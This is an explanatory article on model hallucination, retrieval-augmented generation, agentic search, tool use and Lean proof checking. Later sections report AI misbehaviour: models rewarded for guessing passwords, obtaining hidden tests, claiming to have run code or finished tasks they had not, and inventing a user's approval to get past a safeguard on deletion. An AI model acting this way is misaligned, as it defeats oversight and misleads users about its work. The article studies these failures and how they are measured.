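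Claude Fable 5.2 resembles Model A. Artificial Analysis ranks it first for accuracy, at 79%, with a net score of 67. This implies that it answered about 12% of questions incorrectly, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, also came first for accuracy, but the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* reports that it ranked 15th for avoiding hallucination. By contrast, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 1%. A model can achieve such a low rate by declining almost every question it cannot answer, even if it can answer very few.

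Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) found in *AA-Omniscience* that general ability is a poor guide to how often a model guesses. *KGHaluBench* (2026) shows the effect of abstention more directly with two older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Both correctly described 38.8% of the people and things in its questions, but Llama fabricated descriptions for 30.0% of them and Gemma for 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. However, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which would make them frustrating to use.

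Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, reports correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. On the public AA-Omniscience questions, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more wrong answers. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This was slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error, so the extra answers must have been wrong about as often as they were right. Mythos 5.1 would score higher than Mythos 5 on plain accuracy, but clearly lower if each wrong answer lost three points.

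Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 separately, with a different set-up. The model answered 67% of questions correctly and had a net score of 43, which implies that it answered about 24% incorrectly and abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 9%.

### When the answer is in the input

A birthday that appears only in one obituary is hard for a model to recall. If a search program finds the obituary and adds it to the input, the model only has to locate the date and copy it. A model can learn this kind of copying from millions of other texts, so it can give the right birthday for someone who never appeared in its training data. The singleton rate then matters much less, if the search finds the right document and the document is correct.

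Kalai and colleagues point out that search does not remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds no convincing answer, a test that gives no points for "I don't know" still rewards a guess, and a model trained to do well on such tests may also guess when a user's documents lack the answer. Search also does not help with every error. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, although the whole word was in the question. Letters are hard for models to count because models receive words as tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, got the count right by spelling the word out one letter at a time.

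## Retrieving documents before answering

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program divides a collection of documents into passages ahead of time and builds a searchable index of them. When someone asks a question, the program picks the passages most likely to contain the answer and adds them to the model's input.

Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot, "Can I carry unused leave into next year?" The answer is in the staff handbook, which is hundreds of pages long.

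### Splitting the handbook into passages

The program first cuts the handbook into pieces short enough to search individually. Lewis, Perez and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), the paper that introduced the term RAG.

Dividing documents into passages of fixed length is simple, but it can separate a rule from the heading that limits it. If "Part-time staff only" ends one passage and the rule begins the next, the rule seems to apply to everyone. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, describe two remedies. The first is to process the whole document before dividing it, so that each passage's representation also reflects the surrounding text. The second is to have a model divide the document where the subject changes. Both usually need an extra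 pass through the documents.

### Matching by meaning and by shared words

An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector. Its training gives a question and a passage that answers it vectors that point in similar directions. When the employee's question arrives, the model turns that into a vector too, and the program compares it with the passages by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

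Here q · d is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results, and |q| and |d| are the vectors' lengths. This invented example uses vectors of two numbers, though real ones contain hundreds or thousands. The question's vector is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Passage | Vector | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Staff may roll over up to five days of holiday each January." | (4, 3) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
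| B: "Unused parental leave expires when the child turns eight." | (12, 5) | 36 + 20 = 56 | 56 / (5 × 13) = 0.86 |
| C: "The canteen closes at 3 pm on Fridays." | (4, −3) | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 / (5 × 5) = 0 |

Passage A ranks first even though it shares no words with the question. Passage B has the largest dot product only because its vector is long. Dividing by the vectors' lengths corrects for that. Some systems, including the one Lewis and colleagues built, rank by the dot product alone, which can work well if the embedding model was trained for it.

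An older method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question:

score(q, d) = Σ_t IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k + 1) / [f(t, d) + k × (1 − b + b × |d| / L)]

The sum runs over the words t in the question. IDF(t) is larger for rarer words, f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |d| is now the number of words in the passage, and L is the average passage length. The setting k controls how quickly repeated words stop adding to the score, and b controls how much the score drops for long passages. BM25 would rank passage B first because it contains "unused" and "leave". Passage A would score zero, as would a passage about the canteen's opening hours.

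Vector search and BM25 each do better on some kinds of question. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their vector search with BM25, the share of exactly correct answers to a set of real search queries fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. On a fact-checking task, BM25 was slightly better, perhaps because the claims named specific people and things. Tang and colleagues consider BM25 the safer choice for proper names, identifiers and computer code.

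Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, scores a passage by adding up 1/(60 + rank) for each list in which it appears. Passage A is first in the vector list and absent from the BM25 list, so it scores 1/61, or about 0.016. Passage B is second in the vector list and first in the BM25 list, so it scores 1/62 + 1/61, or about 0.033, which puts the wrong passage at the top of the merged list.

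### Reranking and answering

A reranker can correct the order. The embedding model turned the passages into vectors before anyone asked the question, so it never processed the question and a passage together. A reranker processes them together, which makes it more accurate but too slow to use on a whole collection. The system therefore applies it only to a short list, where it should move passage A above passage B because the employee did not ask about parental leave.

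In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) reranked the top 20 results for questions about finance and English grammar. The average nDCG@10 score rose from 45.5 to 48.0 out of 100. This score is higher when the relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results.

Finally, the system places the best passages in the model's input, usually with an instruction to answer from them. Passage A makes "five days" a likely answer but does not guarantee it, because the model may misread the passage or rely on its parametric knowledge.

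### The original formula

Lewis and colleagues treated the choice of passage as uncertain and combined the answers that different passages would produce:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is an answer, and z is one of the retrieved passages. The retriever gives p(z | x), the weight of each passage, and the language model gives p(y | x, z), the probability of the answer given that passage. In practice the sum covers only the top few passages, so the result is approximate.

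Suppose the retriever gives passage A a weight of 0.7 and passage B a weight of 0.3. If the model gives "five days" a probability of 0.9 with passage A and 0.1 with passage B, the answer's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

The formula let Lewis and colleagues train the retriever and the language model together. Training made correct answers more probable, partly by giving more weight to passages that led to them, so nobody had to label the right passage for each question. With retrieval, the language model, which had about 400 million weights, gave exactly the right answer to 44.5% of the search queries in the final test. The best closed-book model in the comparison had 11 billion weights and scored 36.6%.

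A second version of the system could rely on a different passage for each token. In one test, it wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway that mentioned two of his novels. The relevant passage had a high weight at the start of each title, but the weights then evened out across the passages. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the model could finish the titles from parametric knowledge once a passage had supplied the first word.

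Most current systems put all the chosen passages into one long input and let the model combine them, rather than using this sum. This method also works with commercial models whose weights a developer cannot change. Increasingly, the model also writes its own search queries.

### Agentic search

In a standard RAG system, developers fix the sequence of steps in advance. In agentic search, the model decides during its work what to search for and when to stop. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, give an example of a question that needs this: "What are the specs of the server used in Project X?" The project's documents mention only the server's ID, and the specifications are in another database. A model could answer as follows:

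1. Query: search for the server used in Project X.
2. Read: find the server's ID in a project document.
3. Judge sufficiency: note that the specifications are still missing.
4. Search again: look up the ID in the other database, then return to step 2.

The loop ends when the model rates the evidence as sufficient or reaches a limit on searches. Google's system has a separate component for the third step, which compares the question with the retrieved passages and a draft answer. In another of Rashtchian and Juan's examples, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so this component triggers a new search for "rashes" or "adverse events". Google reports that the system is up to 34% more accurate than standard RAG. The system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly even when it had to choose among four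 document collections.

Microsoft researchers found a larger improvement on questions about companies' financial filings, which averaged about 140 pages. In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) gave models tools to search a collection, find words within a document and open it at a chosen line. GPT-5-mini answered 92% of the questions correctly with these tools, compared with 24% with traditional RAG. It answered 94% correctly when the researchers gave it the correct page directly.

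The size of another improvement reported by Microsoft depends heavily on the baseline. On BRIGHT, a test in which finding the right document takes reasoning, the best agentic system ranked a correct document first 49.6% of the time. Suresh and colleagues describe this as a 5.9-fold improvement over a single search, which scored 8.4%. But that search used a company search engine that sacrifices some accuracy for speed. The improvement is less than twofold over the best embedding model, which scored 27.8%.

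*Beyond Semantic Similarity*, by Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA, makes a fairer comparison, because the agent and the single search used the same embedding model. The agent's nDCG@10 was 4.9 points higher on business documents and 12.5 points higher on BRIGHT. A mathematics problem may be worded very differently from the theorem that solves it, but a model can work out which theorem to look for. The agent averaged 107 seconds and about 764,000 input tokens per question, while the single search averaged 0.67 seconds.

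### When more searching helps

For a simple question, a second search adds little. *AutoSearch* (2026) had an older model, Qwen2.5-14B, run a fixed number of searches. One search was nearly enough when a single fact answered the question. On questions that combined several facts, accuracy peaked at three searches and then fell. *IG-Search* (2026) measured how much useful information each search added. For single-fact questions, the figure dropped from 1.18 for the first search to 0.24 for the second. For multi-step questions, it fell more gradually, from 0.91 to 0.68 and then 0.31.

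Agents also do not always choose better passages than a well-built fixed system. Ferrazzi and colleagues found that an agent was better at deciding whether and how to reword a question. But a fixed system that reworded every question and reranked the results scored 49.5 on the finance and grammar collections, compared with the agent's 43.9. The agent repeated its search only about 10% of the time, and about half of the documents from those repeat searches were the same as before.

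In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) compared six agents on 830 difficult questions. All used the same search engine and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, where people had marked the documents that contained the answer. GLM 5.1 was the most accurate, at 74.1%, with a median of 14 searches per question. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, scored 38.0% with 33 searches.

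Accuracy depended largely on whether an agent found the key documents. On 366 questions where some agents found at least one key document and others found none, those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Depending on the agent, between 77% and 94% of searches found no new relevant document. Long searches are partly a result of failure, since an agent that has not found the answer keeps looking.

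Continuing to search does not help if the model has misunderstood the question. In this study, GLM 5.1 was asked for the state bird of a place that bordered a region of a neighbouring country. It assumed that the place could be outside the United States, chose Uttarakhand in India, and interpreted the other clues to fit. The correct answer was the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho.

*SciExplore* (2026) found instead that systems that searched more answered questions about scientific databases more accurately. The findings are compatible, since some of the weakest systems in *SciExplore* averaged fewer than two searches, which may be too few for such questions, while every agent in Liu and Zhu's study typically made at least 14. Neither comparison isolates the effect of searching, because the systems also differed in other abilities.

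Searching can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *NoteVQA* (2026) tested the model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 252 questions about images, with and without search. Search corrected 33 wrong answers and made 28 correct ones wrong, a net gain of five.

A system can save time and money by first deciding whether a question needs a search. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, by Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), describes a system that answers from memory and rates its confidence in that answer. If the rating is too low, it searches trusted sources on the subject, then the open web, and returns an apology if neither supports an answer. The confidence rating is the weak point, because models are poor at estimating which questions they can answer correctly, according to Tang and colleagues. Still, skipping the search can save a lot of time. In one system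 that Tang and colleagues review, a question took 0.35 seconds without a search, about 3 seconds with one search and 27 seconds with several.

### Knowledge graphs and very long inputs

Besides text, a knowledge graph stores connections between things. For the server question, it might contain a link from "Project X" to the server's ID and another from the ID to the specifications. A retriever can follow both links even if no document mentions both the project and the specifications. Microsoft's GraphRAG also groups related items and has a model summarise each group, which helps with questions about a whole collection of documents.

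Building the graph takes a lot of computation because a language model usually has to process every document to extract the links. *TERAG* (2025) describes this as a significant barrier to large-scale use and proposes a method that needs less computation. Answering can also take more computation. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) found that one version of GraphRAG's inputs grew from 7,800 to 40,000 tokens as tasks became harder, and that much of the added text was often redundant.

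Agentic search can partly replace a graph by following connections one query at a time. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue et al., 2026) compared ordinary passage retrieval with five graph methods. Agentic search narrowed the gap between them, but the graph methods kept an advantage on complex multi-step questions. A graph is therefore most likely to be worth building when the documents change slowly and many people ask such questions.

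Evidence from a working scientific facility is weaker. In *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), the system that combined a graph with agentic search found the most essential information, but its lead was not statistically significant. The paper recommends that organisations invest in reranking before adding agents.

Another option is to skip retrieval and put every document in the input. Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, using the manuals for three factory machines and 162 safety questions. Averaged over two small OpenAI models, 73.1% of answers were correct with all three manuals in the input, compared with 65.4% with vector search and about 61% with keyword search. But including the full manuals cost 26 times as much per question as vector search.

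More than a quarter of the answers were wrong even with everything in the input, so failure to retrieve the right passage cannot explain those errors. The models may have missed or misread the relevant text, and some of the manuals' information was in diagrams and warning labels. Larger models would probably have done better.

According to *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025), very long inputs suit questions whose evidence is spread throughout a document, while retrieval suits those that depend on a few passages. Some collections are also too large to fit in a model's input. GPT-5.5 accepts about a million tokens, whereas the Wikipedia passages that Lewis and colleagues used contained about two billion words.

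### Where the errors come from

A wrong answer can result from bad searching or bad reading. Let h be the chance that the retrieved passages contain the answer, r the chance that the model then answers correctly, and m the chance that it answers correctly without such a passage. Overall accuracy is

accuracy = hr + (1 − h)m

With invented but plausible values, better searching helps more than perfect reading:

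| System | h | r | m | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.76 + 0.04 = 0.80 |
| Better search | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.855 + 0.02 = 0.875 |
| Perfect reading | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 + 0.04 = 0.84 |

This is because the model already reads well, while the search misses a fifth of the answers. If h were 0.95 and r were 0.7, accuracy would be 0.675. A perfect search would raise it only to 0.70, but raising r to 0.8 would raise it to 0.77.

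Developers can estimate h by checking whether the retrieved passages contain the answer, and r by giving the model the right passage directly. GPT-5-mini's 94% in the Microsoft study is an estimate of r for financial questions. An estimate of m comes from Lewis and colleagues, whose system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. This measure differs from closed-book accuracy because it covers only questions on which the search failed. Those questions may be unusually obscure, and the irrelevant passages may mislead the model.

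Liu and Zhu found that systems with similar accuracy can need different fixes. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 68.6% and Kimi K2.6 scored 69.2%, but DeepSeek had found none of the key documents in most of its errors, while Kimi had found at least one in 52% of its errors.

The formula treats the evidence as a single item, but many questions need several. If an answer depends on two passages and a search has an independent 80% chance of finding each, it will find both only 64% of the time. This helps explain why a single search does badly on multi-step questions.

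Differences in wording lower h, as when the employee asks about "leave" and the handbook says "holiday". One remedy is to have a model invent an answer and search with that, since an answer usually resembles the right passage more than the question does. When Ferrazzi and colleagues tried this, the retrieval score rose from 66.2 to 81.1 on a fact-checking task but fell slightly on the finance and grammar questions. Splitting a document in the wrong place also lowers h when it leaves half of the answer in a passage that the search does not return.

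An out-of-date index has the same effect because it doesn't contain the current answer. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. Their system named about 70% of the office-holders correctly when the index and the question were from the same year. It named only 12% of the 2016 office-holders with the 2018 index, and only 4% of the 2018 office-holders with the 2016 index. Replacing the index updated the answers without further training.

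Information lost from PDF files is harder to notice. A scanned page is only an image until software recognises its text, and a table can lose its columns when a program extracts the words. The search then has nothing useful to match, even though a person can read the page easily.

A long input can lower r because models tend to make less use of information in the middle. Retrieving more passages therefore raises h but may lower r. Passages that resemble the right one also lower r. If the model receives both passages A and B, it may tell the employee that unused leave lasts until a child turns eight.

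Extra text does not always have this effect. Liu and Zhu gave GPT-4o the documents that contained the answers, then repeated the test with other relevant documents added. It answered 87.4% of the questions correctly the first time and 87.5% the second. But the added documents were useful background, so the result may not hold for passages that seem relevant but answer a different question.

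## Tools that calculate, run code or check a proof

A search can return only what is already in the collection. Many questions have answers that nobody has written down, such as the product of two long numbers or the output of a new program. A language model can get these answers by calling a tool, a program that runs outside the model and returns a result.

### The tool-call loop

Suppose someone asks a model how much a theatre earned by selling 48,317 tickets at $62.94 each. If the model can use a calculator, it might answer as follows:

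1. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as `calculator("48317 * 62.94")`.
2. The software around the model recognises the format, pauses the model and sends the expression to the calculator.
3. The calculator returns 3041071.98, and the software adds this number to the model's input.
4. The model continues from the longer input. It can answer "$3,041,071.98" or write another request.

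*Agentic Large Language Models* calls the surrounding software a harness. The model does only the first and last steps, both by predicting text. It could miscopy the price as 62.49 in the first step or misreport the total in the last, and the calculator would not detect either mistake.

*ReAct* (2022) prompted models to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as searching Wikipedia. *Toolformer* (2023) had a model insert tool calls into ordinary text, then trained it on the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict.

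Developers now usually train models on whole tasks. A model first learns the format for tool calls from worked examples. It then attempts many tasks with working tools, and a program or judge model scores the results. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce the sequences of calls that earned high scores.

This method can also teach models bad habits. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks opened on a login screen, gave the model no password and rewarded it for guessing one. In a later test with different tasks, every Claude model tried to guess or find a password every time. Anthropic temporarily removed about half of its computer-use training environments because they rewarded such shortcuts or made them possible.

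### What a tool's output settles

| Tool | What the output settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | The value of the expression | Whether it was the right expression |
| Running code | Whether the code runs, and what it prints | Whether the test was the right one |
| Database | What the record contains | Whether the record is correct |
| Proof checker | Whether a formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement means what its author intended |

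A model might write a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year and test it on 2023 and 2024. Both tests pass, but the function wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. Models often write their own tests, so the same error can affect both the code and the test that should expose it.

Code can also pass tests because the model found the answers. Anthropic searched its training records for episodes in which a model obtained solutions or hidden tests from outside the task and earned a reward for it. On a large group of coding tasks, this happened in about 0.06% of Claude Mythos 5.1's episodes and 0.12% to 0.44% of earlier models' episodes. Attempts were far more common, although Anthropic notes that whether an attempt is wrong often depends on context.

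### How much tools reduce errors

Medicine offers a useful test because doctors rely on many standard formulas, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of a stroke. Goodell, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Agents Can Use Tools to Perform Clinical Calculations*, tested models on 48 kinds of calculation. Across 10,000 trials, they compared unaided models with models that had retrieved documents, a code interpreter or purpose-built medical calculators. The calculators helped most, cutting the share of wrong answers from 88% to 16% for a Llama model and from 64% to 4.8% for a GPT model.

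Better arithmetic may explain only part of this improvement. A purpose-built calculator also supplies the medical formula, which a model writing its own code has to recall. Many of the remaining errors probably occur when the model chooses the wrong calculator or takes the wrong values from the patient's notes.

In *ReTool* (2025), Feng, Huang and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion weights to run code while it reasoned, and compared it with a version that learned to reason only in text. On AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the model with code answered 67% of the problems correctly after 400 training steps, while the text-only version answered 40% after 1,080. However, the model with code also began with a set of worked examples, so the tool may not explain the whole difference.

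The gain is smaller when a model already makes few errors. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its model o4-mini scored 92.7% on that year's AIME without tools and 99.5% with Python. AIME problems each have a single numerical answer, and such problems suit code unusually well.

Models sometimes skip a tool they need. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 14 tasks that code could solve. GPT-4o with a code interpreter tended to multiply small numbers correctly in text and to use code for very large ones. It made mistakes with numbers in between because it often tried to multiply them in text too. On some tasks, a weaker model did better than a stronger one because it used code more often. None of the seven prompting methods tested reliably made models use code when they needed it. These models are now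 old, but the decision to call a tool is still a prediction by the model, so a model with a calculator might not use it.

### What a proof checker establishes

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small part of it, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules. According to *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026), a successful check establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions used. A language model can invent a plausible step in an ordinary proof, but the kernel will reject a Lean proof that depends on an invalid step.

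In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and supplied a Lean proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem about logical formulas such as

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)

The task is to decide whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable makes the formula true. With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. According to the hypothesis, every method takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some constant *c* greater than 0.

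Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses, the bracketed parts of the formula:

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The running time therefore eventually falls below 2^(*cn*) for any proposed value of *c*, so the hypothesis is false.

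The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared the Lean statement with the intended result and found the statement correct, because the weaker bound is still low enough to refute the hypothesis. Lean has therefore checked the refutation, but not the exact running time in the paper. Lean could not have compared the statement with the intended result, because it had only the formal statement.

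Someone could also wrongly conclude from the correct theorem that computers can now solve 3-SAT quickly. The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.75 when *n* is 2⁶⁴ and still 0.5 when *n* is 2²⁵⁶, before counting the constant hidden in the "O". Szeider calculated that the algorithm with the paper's bound tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds that results which assumed the hypothesis may still be true, but they have lost that support.

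### When the formal statement is wrong

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example of a statement that looks right but isn't. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The post's Lean version uses natural numbers instead, which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts this version as well formed, even though it can't be proved.

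Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would notice that mistake. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made one in a version of the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A condition such as (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0 looks as if it requires two primes to add up to *n*. But when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for every even *n* from 6 upwards. For *n* = 20, Lean computes 6 − 20 as 0.

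Karazoupis' proof passed all six kernel checks. The checkers worked correctly, but the theorem they checked was not the Goldbach conjecture. An ordinary calculation then tested 999,998 even numbers and found that 3 and 3 were the wrong primes for all but one of them, presumably 6.

An expert can usually spot such a mistake in a two-line statement. But according to Xena, Lean's statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. Xena describes the completed proof itself as the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because an error in a definition would often make the classification false and so impossible to prove. But a proof is still weaker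 evidence than a check of the definitions, because an error can also make a theorem easier to prove, as Karazoupis' did.

Sometimes the Lean code proves a different result from the one in the paper's title. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily believe that Lean had checked the main result.

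The written argument can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A model's translation of a proof into Lean counts as successful if Lean accepts it, even if the model replaced some of the original steps. The Lean proof can then establish the theorem without showing that the written proof is correct. A mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written proof therefore has to check that step separately.

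### Errors in the checker

Proof checkers can have bugs too. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, that Lean accepted in July 2026 because its kernel was missing a check. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug. De Moura, who created Lean, still recommends using a second checker, since the false proof needed a different bug in each. Lean's documentation describes another false proof that both checkers accepted.

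A proof can mislead without relying on a bug. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) redefined the plus sign as multiplication in one line of code, and Lean then accepted a proof that 1 + 0 = 0. The standard checking tools displayed the equation without warning. Anyone who relies on an AI-written proof therefore has to check what its symbols mean as well as whether it passes.

The same limits apply when models use Lean to check software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 described a program in Lean and produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find errors. But a proof about the program covers only its formal description and the stated requirements. If either leaves out a way the program can fail, the proof will not cover that failure. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that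 sells verification services, so they have an interest in this point, but it follows from how proof checkers work.

### Misreporting what a tool returned

Even when a tool returns the right result, the model may report something else. Anthropic measures two failures of this kind. "Input hallucination" means inventing or seriously misrepresenting what is in a file, a tool's output or an earlier message from the user, such as reporting one failure when a test log lists two. A "false completion claim" is a statement that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not, such as saying that all the tests passed without running them.

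Anthropic found examples of invented inputs while monitoring Claude Fable 5.1 inside the company. In one, the model needed the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. It quoted the user approving the deletion, but the user had never written those words. In another, it had to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user had told it "well done Claude!" and reset the count, although it had invented the user's name. These cases were very rare, but the first shows how an invented input can defeat a safeguard.

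Anthropic compared models by running about 4,100 investigations of each, based on roughly 2,100 scenarios. In each investigation, another model tried to draw out bad behaviour. It could play the user, invent tool results or give the tested model real tools on an isolated computer. A judge model scored the transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models and falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often.

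Anthropic treats the scores mainly as a way to compare models, because the judge scored every transcript for every behaviour, including many in which the behaviour was unlikely to arise. The scores therefore cannot be read as error rates in ordinary use. Another Claude model, Mythos 5, served as the judge and as one of the investigators, and it might overlook errors that it would make itself. The audit also had limited coverage of very long tasks, where a model has more tool results to track and more chances to misreport them.

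Anthropic also used a classifier to count training episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Other recent models were between 0.16% and 0.30%, so Mythos 5.1's rate was among the lowest but not clearly the lowest. The classifier flagged only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

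*Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (2025), by the research lab Transluce, describes tests of OpenAI's o3 without a tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway. In one conversation, it gave a number it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying error. Transluce suggests that one cause may be that o3's reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in its input, so it had no record of how it had reached its answer.

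OpenAI tried to reduce such behaviour in GPT-5 by training it on impossible tasks, some with tools that were switched off or returned errors, and rewarding it for admitting that it could not finish. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts in one test, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5, according to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025). This test and Anthropic's audit used different methods, so they do not show which company's models are more honest, but newer models did better in both.

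False claims about tool use are easier to detect than most fabrications, because the harness can log every call. A model's claim to have run tests is false if the log contains no test run. It is harder to check whether a model's summary of a long output is fair, since someone has to read the output and decide whether the summary omits anything important.

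## When retrieved evidence is missing, false or contradicts the model

Suppose a model searches for the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The passages it retrieves may describe the bridge without giving the year, in which case the model should abstain or rely on its memory. They may correctly give 1932 when the model recalls 1930, and the model should then follow them. Or they may wrongly give 1931, and the model should reject them. The last two cases are hard to tell apart because the passages may disagree with the model's memory in both.

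### Passages that lack the answer

A passage can be closely related to a question without answering it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage about the error's usual causes is relevant but does not name a laboratory.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call passages sufficient if they contain enough information for a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. The leaflet is sufficient for the question about the bridge, even though its date is wrong. The definition is usable in practice because a system can check for sufficiency before anyone knows the right answer.

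People first labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages by whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question. One such question asks when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The passages are sufficient because they identify the publisher as the British Railways Board and give its years of operation as 1963 to 2001. The sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to show which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

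Joren and colleagues then tested whether a model could do the labelling. They told Gemini 1.5 Pro to break each question into steps, answer the steps from the passages, and then give a label. With one worked example in the prompt, its labels matched the human labels 93% of the time. A simpler method, which only checked whether the passages contained the known correct answer, matched them 81% of the time.

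On the same 115 pairs, models often answered when they should have abstained:

| Model | Wrong with sufficient passages | Wrong with insufficient passages | Abstained with insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |

Only 52 of the pairs had insufficient passages, so one answer changes these percentages by about two points.

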